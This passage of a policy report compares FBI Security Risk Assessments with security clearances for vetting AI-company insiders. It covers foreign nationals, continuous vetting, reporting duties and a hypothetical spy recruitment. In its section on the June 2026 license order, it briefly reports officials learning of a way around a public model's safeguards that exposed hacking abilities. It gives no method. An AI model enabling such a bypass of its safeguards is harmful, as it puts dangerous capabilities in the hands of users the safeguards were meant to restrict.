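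Denial figures for clearances are harder to compare. *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense* (Carney and Marshall-Mies, 2000) reports that in 1998 the department issued 308,495 Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances and denied 890, or about 1 in 350. It also revoked 1,818 clearances. For access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence with extra restrictions, it made 90,184 determinations and issued 224 denials.

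On these figures, the deeper investigation led to fewer refusals than the SRA. But the department also dropped 14,703 cases with disqualifying factors because the person was no longer under its authority, for example after leaving the job. If these cases are counted as refusals, the refusal rate is about 4%. Some of these people may have left because they expected a refusal, and others for unrelated reasons. The SRA figures are similarly uncertain, since applicants or their laboratories had withdrawn 1,080 requests by the end of 2004.

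The 1998 figures predate SEAD 4 and are a weak guide to current rates. Low refusal rates also don't show that either system is lenient, because people who expect to fail may never apply.

### Three candidates

The difference between the systems is easiest to see with people who have something in their past that might count against them. The three candidates below are imaginary, and all are US citizens.

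**The consultant.** A chip designer owes $200,000 and has stopped paying two of his lenders. He is also paid to advise a research institute abroad, and he has not told anyone about this work.

He would pass the SRA, because neither debt nor consulting for foreigners is on the list. The FBI could restrict him only if the institute belonged to a terrorist organization or a government that sponsors terrorism, or if a federal agency already suspected him of being a foreign agent.

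A clearance adjudicator who knew the facts would very probably refuse him. The debts alone might be forgivable if, say, an illness had caused them and he had agreed a repayment plan. The consulting might also have been acceptable if he had declared it and a security office had found no conflict. But he left it off his questionnaire, which creates problems under Guidelines B, E and L, and the debts suggest a motive for selling information. His best chance would be to correct the form before anyone confronted him. If he kept quiet and investigators never heard about the institute, the adjudicator would know only about the debts.

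A database administrator stole a car twenty years ago, when she was 22. The offence carried up to three years in prison, but the judge gave her probation. She has not been in trouble since.

She would fail the SRA, because it depends on the sentence the crime could have brought, and the law sets no time limit. Her age at the time, her later career and her employer's opinion are irrelevant. The inspector general noted one remedy, which is to persuade the state or local authorities to expunge the conviction from their own and other databases.

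She would have a good chance of getting a clearance. Guideline J allows for the passage of time, good employment and other evidence of rehabilitation, and most of the nine whole-person factors favour her. She would need to admit the conviction, because hiding it now would look much worse than the theft.

The clearance system also has a short list of its own, in the 2008 Bond Amendment, but its rule on convictions is much narrower than the SRA's. According to the U.S. Code, the rule applies only to people who were sentenced by a US court to more than one year in prison and served at least one year. It bars them only from SCI, special access programmes, and Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and materials. Agencies can waive the bar in deserving cases. The car thief never went to prison, so the bar doesn't affect her. If she had served 18 months, she would need a waiver for SCI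 but could still get an ordinary Top Secret clearance.

Nine months ago, a software engineer smoked marijuana at a party in a state where recreational use is legal. He has not used it since.

In its July 2024 guidance to laboratories, the FBI said that someone who has used marijuana within the past year can still be restricted, even where state law allows it. Under that guidance, the engineer would fail the SRA now but pass if he waited another three months.

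The one-year rule may not last. Older instructions for the SRA form, in the FBI's *Bioterrorism Preparedness Act Entity/Individual Information*, define an unlawful user in much the same words as a 1997 regulation on gun purchases. That regulation let the FBI infer current use from a single incident in the past 12 months. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) changed it in January 2026 because courts had repeatedly required evidence of regular use. ATF's *Revising Definition of "Unlawful User of or Addicted to Controlled Substance"* (2026) also shows how little officials had come to rely on the old test. Of the about 9,163 gun transfers that the FBI blocked because of drug records in fiscal year 2025, ATF did not refer 8,893 for further investigation.

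In the summer of 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Hemani* that the Second Amendment limits the ban on gun ownership by unlawful drug users (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User*, 2026). The ruling doesn't carry over to the SRA, because nobody has a constitutional right to keep anthrax. ATF's new definition doesn't bind the SRA either, but the gun ban and the SRA law use the same phrase, which gives a rejected applicant an argument for applying it.

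Medical cannabis users may fare better. The Justice Department has moved state-authorized medical cannabis to a less restricted legal category. According to *ATF Posts Draft Document Acknowledging Medical Cannabis Scheduling Change* (2026), from NORML, a group that campaigns for legalization, a draft gun-purchase form no longer treats people who use only such products as unlawful users.

The Bond Amendment prohibits agencies from granting a clearance at any level to a current unlawful drug user or addict, with no waiver. It is hard to decide when somebody stops being a user. In one case, the Department of Energy's *PSH 25 0029* (2025), a security office invoked the amendment against a person who admitted in June 2024 to using cocaine twice between that March and May. The engineer used marijuana only once, and much less recently. If the adjudicator accepts that he has stopped, Guideline H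 applies, and he can point to nine months of abstinence and sign a promise to stay off drugs. He might well be cleared, though he couldn't be sure of it, and he would have little chance if he said he planned to use marijuana again.

On these facts, the SRA would bar the car thief and, on the FBI's published reading, the marijuana user. It would approve the consultant, the one a counterintelligence officer would worry about most. A clearance adjudicator would probably approve the first two and reject the consultant if the investigation uncovered his work for the institute.

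### Refusals and appeals

When the government refuses someone under the SRA, the laboratory must keep that person from reaching any select agents, for example by taking back keys or changing locks. The person doesn't necessarily lose their job, and the Federal Select Agent Program lets laboratories bring a restricted person into the area if an approved colleague escorts and watches them and the agents are locked away.

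The eCFR's *Administrative review* gives the applicant 180 days to appeal in writing and requires them to state the factual basis. They remain restricted in the meantime. Since the rule is a list of facts, the most promising argument is usually that the government got the facts wrong. By January 2005, 20 of the 72 restricted people had appealed and 6 had succeeded. The inspector general added that the burden of proof generally rests with the applicant, but people can appeal as often as they like.

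A failed appeal counts as final agency action, so the applicant can take the matter to federal court. This right is weaker for a suspected foreign agent, because both the agency and the judge can consider evidence kept secret from the applicant. If the judge thinks the applicant should have a chance to respond, the judge can order the government to provide a summary or an edited version of that evidence.

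Clearance applicants get a fuller hearing inside the government but much less help from the courts. As Carney and Marshall-Mies described the Defense Department's procedure in 2000, an applicant first receives a written statement of reasons and can reply. A contractor's employee can then ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, with witnesses and cross-examination, and either side can appeal to a board of three judges. Military personnel and civilian employees appeal to a three-member board in their own agency, two of whose members work outside security. These appellants can appear in person before an administrative judge, who makes a recommendation to the board.

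An applicant who loses at this stage usually can't get a court to reconsider the merits. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington state after the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal convictions and his failure to disclose some of them. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board had no authority to review the substance of the Navy's decision. The court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the agency responsible for protecting secrets should be the one to predict whether a person might betray them.

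The board could still check whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures. Courts have also allowed some constitutional claims. But if the engineer thinks an adjudicator gave too much weight to her parents, she will struggle to find anyone outside the executive branch who can overrule the decision. SEAD 4 creates no right to judicial review.

### Predictability and discretion

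The SRA's main virtue is that its results are predictable. Applicants can check the list before they apply for a job, and a famous scientist with a felony conviction is treated the same as a janitor with one. An official who dislikes an applicant's accent or politics has few opportunities to act on it. The fixed list also makes mistakes easier to correct, because whether a court record belongs to the applicant is a question of fact.

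The marijuana case shows that even a list needs some interpretation. A more serious objection is that consistency is worth less if the rule treats people alike who should be treated differently. The SRA produces the same result for the consultant as for someone with no debts and no foreign clients. A foreign intelligence service can also read the list and choose somebody who will pass. SEAD 4 is public too, but an adjudicator's judgement of a person's whole life is harder to predict.

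There is little evidence on how consistently adjudicators apply the guidelines, and it is old. Carney and Marshall-Mies had 15 senior adjudicators independently decide 13 real cases, with identifying details removed. The adjudicators agreed with each other 81% of the time. In the nine cases where the government's actual decision was available for comparison, their recommendations matched it 62% of the time. Choosing at random between granting and denying would have matched about half the time.

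This probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers chose complex cases to bring out disagreements, and most applicants presumably have much simpler files. The adjudicators were also using an earlier version of the guidelines. But the result is still troubling for people with difficult cases, whose careers may depend on which adjudicator reads their file. The researchers recommended that adjudicators from different offices meet regularly to discuss hard cases, which would be an inexpensive way to reduce the disagreements.

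They also surveyed about 300 adjudicators, judges and appeal board members. The respondents thought the guidelines adequate overall, and rated those on finances, crime, alcohol and drugs highest. They gave the lowest ratings to the guidelines on foreign preference, outside activities, misuse of computer systems and mental disorders. The first three of these cover much of what an AI company would want to know about a possible spy.

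A fixed list could not easily replace such judgements. Millions of Americans have relatives abroad, and a rule that excluded all of them would turn away far more loyal engineers than spies. A rule that ignored relatives would be fairer and more predictable, but it would not catch cases where a foreign government was threatening an employee's parents.

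## How each system treats foreign nationals

A Chinese citizen who came to the United States last year on a work visa can pass an SRA and handle anthrax, but cannot get a security clearance at any level, even with a clean record. This is the most important practical difference between the two systems for AI companies, because they recruit heavily from abroad.

### Who can pass an SRA

The SRA is open to foreigners with a valid immigration status, which means a visa or permanent residence (a green card). The FBI told laboratories in July 2024 that a work permit alone is not enough, because it lets a person work but gives them no legal status. Applicants must also be in the United States when they apply. A foreign birthplace doesn't count against an applicant, but the FBI automatically enrolls everyone born abroad in a Homeland Security service that sends an alert if the person appears again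 in its biometric database.

The main exception is that nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism fail unless they are permanent residents. The list is short and changes with American diplomacy. According to The Center Square, a news service, North Korea has been on it since 2017 and Cuba since 2021. *US removes Syria's state sponsor of terrorism designation* (Carter, 2026) reports that Syria was removed in August 2026. A Syrian scientist on a student visa could therefore fail the SRA before the removal and pass it afterward with no change in their own conduct.

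Only Iran, Cuba and North Korea remain on the U.S. list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to NOTUS's *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*. China and Russia are not on it, so the FBI assessment's nationality bar does not cover the countries that AI companies have most reason to worry about. An Iranian biologist who fled the regime fails the assessment until she gets a green card, while a Chinese biologist whose brother works for Chinese intelligence passes unless a federal agency already suspects the biologist.

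### Clearances and their one exception

A non-citizen, even one who has held a green card for 20 years, can see classified information only with a Limited Access Authorization (LAA). DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* says that an LAA is not a clearance. It covers a single program or project, goes no higher than Secret, and ends when the project does. If the holder sees classified information from outside the project, the government treats that information as compromised. The holder can see classified information supplied by another government only if that government consents in writing.

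Few people qualify for an LAA. A Defense Department checklist, which ATO Pathways reproduces, reserves LAAs for people with a rare skill that a specific defense project urgently needs. It also requires that no citizen who holds a clearance, or could get one, is available.

Before applying for a Limited Access Authorization (LAA), the employer needs either an export license from the State Department or an official decision that the government can disclose the information to the applicant. The official responsible for the contract must endorse the application, and the employer must have an approved plan for controlling what the applicant can reach. The applicant then goes through a Tier 5 investigation, the kind normally used for Top Secret, even though an LAA gives access only up to Secret. Tully Legal's *Procedural Points 5 Gaining a Limited Access Authorization (LAA)* adds that officials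 consider whether they can trust both the applicant and the applicant's country with the material.

The LAA process would be unworkable for an AI company with hundreds of foreign engineers, because the company would have to show for each of them that no suitable American was available. It might work for a single specialist, such as a Norwegian sonar expert on one submarine project. In any case, an LAA gives access to classified information, and model weights are generally unclassified.

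Naturalized citizens and dual citizens are eligible for clearances. Holding a second passport is not disqualifying in itself, though hiding it may be. An adjudicator must still approve each applicant, and the engineer with parents abroad could meet the citizenship rule but be denied a clearance under the foreign influence guideline. Investigators will also find it harder to check the background of someone who has lived overseas. If she had moved to America at 30, most of her former teachers, neighbors and colleagues would be in another country, and any remaining doubt would count against her.

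### How many people a citizens-only rule would exclude

The leading AI companies don't publish how many of their staff are foreign nationals. The best substitute is an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. As Just Security reports it, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated.

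A citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than 70% of the country's leading researchers, because that figure includes immigrants who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Even if half of that group were citizens, the rule would still exclude about a third of leading researchers. These researchers are also not necessarily the people who run the servers where a company keeps its weights.

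More recent figures suggest that the companies' reliance on foreigners is growing. MacroPolo, a think tank project that tracks AI talent, found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier, according to Just Security. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that certified applications for the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers, rose from 10 to 59 at Anthropic and from 20 to 63 at OpenAI between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. These numbers are small and exclude green card holders and people on other visas. Google's applications fell by 64% over the same period, so the trend doesn't extend to the whole industry.

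### The June 2026 license order

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards to keep users from accessing the underlying Mythos model's hacking abilities.

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the bypass narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. White House adviser David Sacks replied that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the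 model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*.

The order applied worldwide and explicitly included Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped build. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for all of them.

The government soon backed down. On June 26, a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again without a license (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Fable 5 remained restricted until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

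We can learn little about insiders from the episode, since officials seem to have worried mainly about what outside users could do with the models. The rule was meant for customers but also covered the foreign staff. As reported, both the ban and the exemption applied to them as a group, without vetting anyone individually.

The government could still issue a similar order for the next model, because the withdrawal covered only the two models. Administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at all American AI companies from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea from an executive order after the industry objected, according to a report that Just Security cites. Companies were still negotiating over their foreign researchers when the order arrived, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*.

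### Deemed exports

The order applied to people inside the United States through a much older rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person is treated as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. For example, a Texas chip company that explains a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian engineer has exported that process to India, even if the engineer never leaves Texas.

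These rules define a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected person such as a refugee. It is unclear whether the June order followed this definition. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order as covering foreign persons, which would exclude green card holders, but Anthropic's statement refers to any foreign national, which would include them.

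Whether a company needs a license depends on the technology and the country. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The employer must apply separately for each person and submit a resume, which officials examine for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. The employee cannot do the controlled work until the license is granted.

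Companies in other industries that employ foreign nationals around sensitive technology use a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may see what. The plan covers physical and computer security, staff screening and training. Defense contractors and chip makers have used such plans for decades.

The rule doesn't currently seem to stop foreign staff from handling most model weights. A January 2025 regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, extended export controls to weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. The June order went further by treating the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers point out that the Commerce Department had published three opinions to the contrary between 2009 and 2014, and that Congress was considering a bill to grant the power the department now claimed. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the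 order exceeded the government's authority.

Export rules may control a model's answers even when they don't control its weights. An engineer who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon might receive controlled information from it. Just Security recommends that companies log what employees ask such models and what the models produce. The arms export rules are stricter and include a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals, so a company might have to exclude them from some weapons tests.

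The table shows how five people would fare under the rules discussed so far, assuming that nothing else counts against them.

| Person | SRA | Security clearance | Deemed-export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizen with parents in China | Can pass | Eligible, but may fail because of the parents | No license needed |
| Chinese citizen with a green card | Can pass | Not eligible | No license needed |
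| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Can pass | Not eligible | License needed for technology controlled for China |
| British citizen on a work visa | Can pass | Not eligible | Exceptions may remove the need for a license |
| Iranian citizen on a work visa | Fails | Not eligible | License needed for technology controlled for Iran |

Any of the first three might have parents in China whom the Chinese government could threaten. Only the clearance process would examine this risk, and only for the naturalized citizen, because it rejects the other two before that stage.

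### Judging contacts instead of passports

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern the export of military equipment and know-how, also contain a more selective test. Section 126.18 lets a foreign company that lawfully receives unclassified American defense technology share it with employees from third countries without asking the U.S. government about each one. The rule dates from August 2011, according to the State Department's *Frequently Asked Questions* on it. Allies had complained that the earlier approach, which required companies to collect information on where employees were born, raised privacy and human rights problems.

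The company must either rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. As Just Security summarizes them, these are:

- trips to any of them on a regular basis
- keeping in touch with their citizens or agents
- a continuing business or financial stake in one of them
- anything else the person does that suggests the technology might be passed on

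Nationality alone does not rule anyone out. Suppose one engineer is a Chinese citizen who left China at 12 with her whole family and has not been back. Her colleague was born in Ohio, flies to Shenzhen every other month and owns a third of a company there. A rule based on citizenship would exclude her and admit him, but a review of foreign contacts would raise far more questions about him.

An American AI company can't use section 126.18 as a legal exemption for its own staff. That section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, or third-country nationals*, covers transfers to or within foreign companies, foreign governments and international organizations. But the rule doesn't stop an American company from using the same test in its own vetting.

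The test isn't especially lenient. Someone who calls her mother in Shanghai every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national, so a strict reading would apply to many loyal immigrants. Like a clearance investigation, the test also depends on honest answers about foreign ties.

### Nationality as a proxy

The best argument for a nationality rule is that it is hard to cheat. A company can check a passport in minutes, without relying on the applicant to be candid about relatives or money. Nationality is also some evidence of exposure to coercion, because citizens of an authoritarian state are likely to have family there and may need its officials to renew their passports.

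But the danger comes from the employee's relatives, who still live abroad after the employee becomes an American citizen. The engineer in the earlier examples was just as exposed after her naturalization as before. A citizens-only rule would have excluded her until she naturalized and then ignored her parents.

The known cases don't settle how much nationality should count. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets, is a Chinese national, but so many AI researchers come from China that one conviction shows little about their average risk. A rule against Chinese and Russian citizens would not have excluded Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI. He has not yet stood trial and is not charged with spying. Citizens also spy, and practically every clearance holder who has betrayed secrets was a citizen, because clearances go only to citizens.

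The loss of talent is a more serious objection. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). China already recruits them through government programs. A researcher who leaves takes years of experience that would be useful to a Chinese competitor even without stolen files. Marcus may be exaggerating, and the order ended too soon to test his prediction, but even a few such departures could do more harm than the rule prevented.

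A blanket rule also treats close allies like every other country. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, called the order "cartoonish" because it shut out Britain along with everyone else. Such a rule is unfair to the many foreigners who would never betray their employer, and employment discrimination law limits a company's freedom to adopt one on its own.

A company would give up much less by reserving only a few jobs for citizens, such as those with direct access to the weights. But it would then have to ask those citizens about their relatives, travel and money abroad, or it would miss people like the man from Ohio. It could ask foreign applicants the same questions, and knowing an applicant's citizenship would then add much less.

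## Checks after access is granted: renewal, automatic alerts and reporting duties

Both systems keep checking people after they gain access, because answers about relatives, travel and money go out of date. An employee who had no debts or foreign ties on the first day may have both two years later, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit someone who joined in good faith. The FBI monitors laboratory workers mainly for arrests. The agencies that grant clearances also monitor money and travel, and they require clearance holders to report a good deal about themselves.

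### Renewing an SRA

An SRA approval lasts at most three years under the current regulation in the eCFR. In July 2004, the CDC's Select Agent Program told laboratories that an assessment was valid for five years. To renew, a person goes through the assessment again, and the FBI asks laboratories to submit the paperwork within 90 days of the expiry date.

Renewal repeats the first check, so it still misses new debts and foreign business ties. Its main benefit for counterintelligence is that FBI analysts check the bureau's classified files again and might find an investigation that began after the previous assessment.

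Between renewals, the FBI relies on two automatic services. One is Rap Back, which alerts the FBI's assessment group whenever police arrest somebody the group has enrolled. Subscribers can also choose to receive alerts about the outcome of a case, a new warrant, an entry in a sex offender registry or a death. Other agencies use Rap Back to monitor schoolteachers and daycare workers, and it suits that purpose because it can quickly reveal an assault or a drug offense. It is less likely to give early warning of spying, because police usually arrest a spy only after somebody else has discovered what the spy was doing.

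An arrest alone does not make someone a restricted person, but an indictment does, so the alert gives analysts a reason to check whether the arrest has led to one.

The other service is Homeland Security's, for applicants born abroad. It sends the FBI group an encounter notice when an applicant's biometrics turn up again, as they might at a border crossing or in a visa application. The notices probably reveal less about applicants who have become citizens, because citizens don't usually give fingerprints when they return to the United States. The FBI doesn't automatically enroll people born in the United States, so an engineer born in Ohio could fly to Shenzhen every other month without triggering a notice.

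In July 2024, the FBI was continuously monitoring 10,736 people at 264 organizations. The CDC oversaw 8,721 of these people and APHIS the other 2,015.

The regulation gives the laboratory the duty to report. Its responsible official must immediately tell the CDC or APHIS when the laboratory ends someone's access, and why. If that person has also been visiting another laboratory, the official must immediately tell the responsible official there. But the access rule does not require scientists to report their own foreign trips, contacts or money. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must run their own reliability checks, which can fill some of this gap.

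### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

For decades, the government kept clearances up to date by repeating the background investigation, at intervals that Walsh and colleagues put at five to ten years. The interval was about five years for Top Secret and ten for Secret. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule on restoring lapsed clearances, in CustomsMobile's *Reinstatement of access authorization*, still uses those limits.

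The obvious weakness is the long gap between investigations. If a foreign service recruited a Secret clearance holder two years after the last investigation, the government might not look at that person's finances again for another eight years. Clearance holders also knew roughly when the next investigation was due, so they had time to prepare. Long processing delays added to the problem. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), one speaker recalled a time when a Top Secret clearance took about two years on average.

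In 2018, the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0, which replaces these reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Computers check records on clearance holders throughout their time in the job, and investigators follow up when something looks wrong. According to the Performance Accountability Council, agencies scheduled 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 but only 73 between April and June 2026. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

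The change also applies to private contractors. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' cleared staff no longer need periodic reinvestigations but must submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. A Secret clearance holder must therefore account for foreign ties and debts twice as often as under the old ten-year cycle.

Continuous vetting may miss problems that the older reinvestigations could find. In a Top Secret reinvestigation, an investigator interviewed people who knew the clearance holder. They might mention that an engineer had become bitter about a missed promotion, which no database records. Under continuous vetting, such interviews mostly happen only if an alert or a report prompts them. The change is still probably an improvement for catching spies, because even a good interview in year five comes too late to prevent a theft in year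 two.

### What an alert contains and who acts on it

Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of information that continuous vetting covers:

- terrorism
- foreign travel
- suspicious financial activity
- criminal activity
- credit
- public records
- information specific to the agency or to the person's eligibility

The data come from government databases, commercial collections of court and tax records, and credit bureaus, according to a privacy notice from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The number of checks depends on how sensitive the job is.

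According to an early article from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, continuous vetting at first checked only for crime and terrorism, with checks for suspicious finances and foreign travel to follow. Those two additions matter most for detecting espionage. Without them, continuous vetting would have been much closer to Rap Back.

When an alert arrives, DCSA staff first decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing, according to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*. An alert may be invalid because, for example, a credit bureau confused two people with similar names. If staff decide to pursue the alert, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide what to do. They can work with the employee to fix the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

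ODNI's July 2024 *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* tell agencies to compare alerts with what employees have reported about themselves and with information from personnel, counterintelligence and insider-threat offices. The comparison is useful because a single record rarely shows much. Paying off a loan or taking a holiday in Austria is normally no cause for concern, but an investigator who saw both alongside a report of odd behavior at work might start asking questions. Agencies must deal immediately with any alert that suggests an imminent and serious threat.

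Continuous vetting can produce a daunting number of alerts. Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reported that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 in a single quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. The department rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000 alerts, as high.

Other agencies are struggling to keep up with the follow-up work, which slows the government's response to alerts. The number of alert cases awaiting further investigation at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

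About 948,000 contractor employees were in continuous vetting by September 2026, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled. Contractors want to know how long alerts about these employees take to resolve, but Jamison quotes no figures. LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the contractor MANTECH, complained that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new jobs or programs. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' own security officers. DCSA replied that it was collecting more information and had trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts.

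An AI company that adopted continuous vetting would have to decide what access an engineer keeps while it investigates an alert about them. Suspending everyone with an open alert would idle many innocent people, but suspending nobody could give a spy weeks to steal the model weights.

### How far the reform has got

GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), citing Performance Accountability Council figures, reports that everyone in a national security job was already in continuous vetting. The remaining work mostly concerns less sensitive jobs. By June 2026, continuous vetting covered 78% of the whole federal workforce, including contractors and the military, up from 72% nine months earlier. It covered 54% of people in "public trust" jobs, who could damage confidence in the government but not national security. The government had meant to enroll all of them by September 2025. It now aims to cover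 the full workforce by September 2028.

The council nevertheless rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting are late. National security staff are in an intermediate version of the system, and the council expects to move them to the full one in fiscal year 2028. Another delayed item is enrolling contractors' staff in Rap Back, which was scheduled to start only in March 2026, although the FBI was already using Rap Back for laboratory workers in 2024. Clearances are therefore not always the stricter system.

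The full version depends on a computer system called the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). The Defense Department began building it in 2016, after two breaches exposed the vetting files of more than 22 million people, and expected to finish in 2019. Czyz (2026, *Personnel Vetting*) told Congress on behalf of GAO that the department had missed that date and later ones, and had paused the work in 2024 to rethink it. The department now plans to modernize the old systems instead of replacing them entirely, and to finish by the end of September 2027.

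By then, the completion date may have changed several more times, since GAO found that the program still lacks a reliable schedule. GAO judged the program's cost estimate more favorably. It puts spending from fiscal year 2025 through 2031 at $2.2 billion, on top of the $2.4 billion the department had already spent on NBIS and the older systems. At the Senate hearing, the same speaker called the program's troubles a disaster and warned that clearance reform could crumble without the program.

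The older systems already produce alerts, so the delays don't mean that continuous vetting has failed. But they suggest that a private company would find it hard to build a similar system itself. If a company kept records of its engineers' debts, foreign relatives and psychiatric treatment in one database, a breach like the earlier ones would give foreign spies a list of whom to approach and how.

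### What clearance holders must report

Some of the most useful information is in no database, so the government requires clearance holders to report it themselves. The main rule is Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), issued by the Security Executive Agent in 2017. Before SEAD 3, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employees, for example, reported this information at their periodic reinvestigations, according to the FAA's *Important Information for Security Clearance Holders*. Now they must report events as they happen.

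**Travel.** Clearance holders must submit an itinerary before any personal trip abroad and normally need approval. The agency can refuse a trip that poses an unacceptable risk and can require a counterintelligence briefing before departure. Travelers must report any change of plan, or any unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico, within five business days of their return.

Clearance holders must report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection, obligation or intimacy, and any contact with foreign nationals in which personal information is exchanged. Casual public contact is exempt. They need to update a report only if the relationship changes significantly.

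Clearance holders must report anyone who tries to get classified information from them, whether by charm, bribery or blackmail, and any journalist who seeks it.

All clearance holders must report bankruptcy and debts more than 120 days overdue. Those with Top Secret access must also report foreign accounts, property and business interests. They must report unusual gains of $10,000 or more too, which the SF-86 doesn't cover. SEAD 3 doesn't require Secret clearance holders to report such gains, which is an odd omission if the aim is to detect bribes.

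Top Secret holders must also report marriages, live-in partners and foreign roommates. Clearance holders at every level must report certain warning signs in colleagues, such as unexplained wealth. Anyone who fails to comply can lose their clearance. ODNI's 2024 standards also require people, including those in less sensitive jobs, to report many changes to their earlier questionnaire answers within three business days.

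These duties produce a lot of paperwork. When SEAD 3 reached private contractors in 2021, it covered more than a million employees at 12,000 facilities, and DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting* acknowledged that it was difficult to have them report each foreign trip individually. The rule on contacts would be even harder for an AI company to follow. Many of its researchers are foreign nationals, and their American colleagues exchange phone numbers with them, share flats with them and sometimes marry them. SEAD 3 lets agencies set separate rules for contacts that are part of the job, and an AI company would need to apply a similar exemption broadly.

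The duty to report meetings with intelligence officers helps even though a spy will not comply. It gives an honest employee a clear instruction at a confusing moment, before a small favor has turned into something they need to hide. It also makes a dishonest employee's silence a violation, which is much easier to prove than espionage.

### A recruitment, month by month

A hypothetical systems administrator, born in the United States, owes $60,000. He has declared the debts, and he passes an SRA and receives a Top Secret clearance on the same day. Few people need both, but an example with both makes them easier to compare.

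In month 14, he attends a conference in Singapore after telling his agency about the trip. A friendly consultant buys him dinner, asks about his work and offers him $5,000 for a short report on the industry. He accepts and tells nobody. The consultant works for a foreign intelligence service, and over the next few months the requests become less innocent and the fees larger. By month 20, he has paid off all his debts. In month 26, he tells his colleagues that he is going hiking, flies to Vienna and spends four days with the consultant.

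| Month | Event | What the FBI would learn through the SRA | What his agency would learn through the clearance system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | The approach in Singapore | Nothing | That he went to Singapore, but not whom he met |
| 20 | His debts vanish | Nothing | Possibly that his balances fell to zero |
| 26 | The trip to Vienna | Nothing | Probably that he traveled, and that he did not report it |
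| 36 | SRA renewal | Nothing, unless a federal agency already suspects him | Nothing new, since no clearance step falls due |
| 60 | Five-year questionnaire | Nothing, since the next renewal is in month 72 | Whatever he admits on the form |

The administrator could pass his SRA renewal without lying. He would also set off neither of the FBI's automatic alerts, because he has no arrests and was born in the United States.

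His agency's best chance in month 14 is that he reports the dinner, as SEAD 3 requires once he and the consultant have exchanged personal information. A security officer could then warn him and perhaps identify the consultant. Otherwise, the agency would know only about his approved trip to a conference.

The money is a better clue, though weaker than it seems. Credit checks mainly help find people in financial trouble, and a man who has just paid off $60,000 of debt looks like a lower risk than before. Large transfers might show up as suspicious financial activity. If the payments add up to $10,000 or more and he did not report them, he has also broken the rule on reporting gains of that size, though he might argue that each payment was an ordinary fee. That rule would not apply if he held only a Secret clearance.

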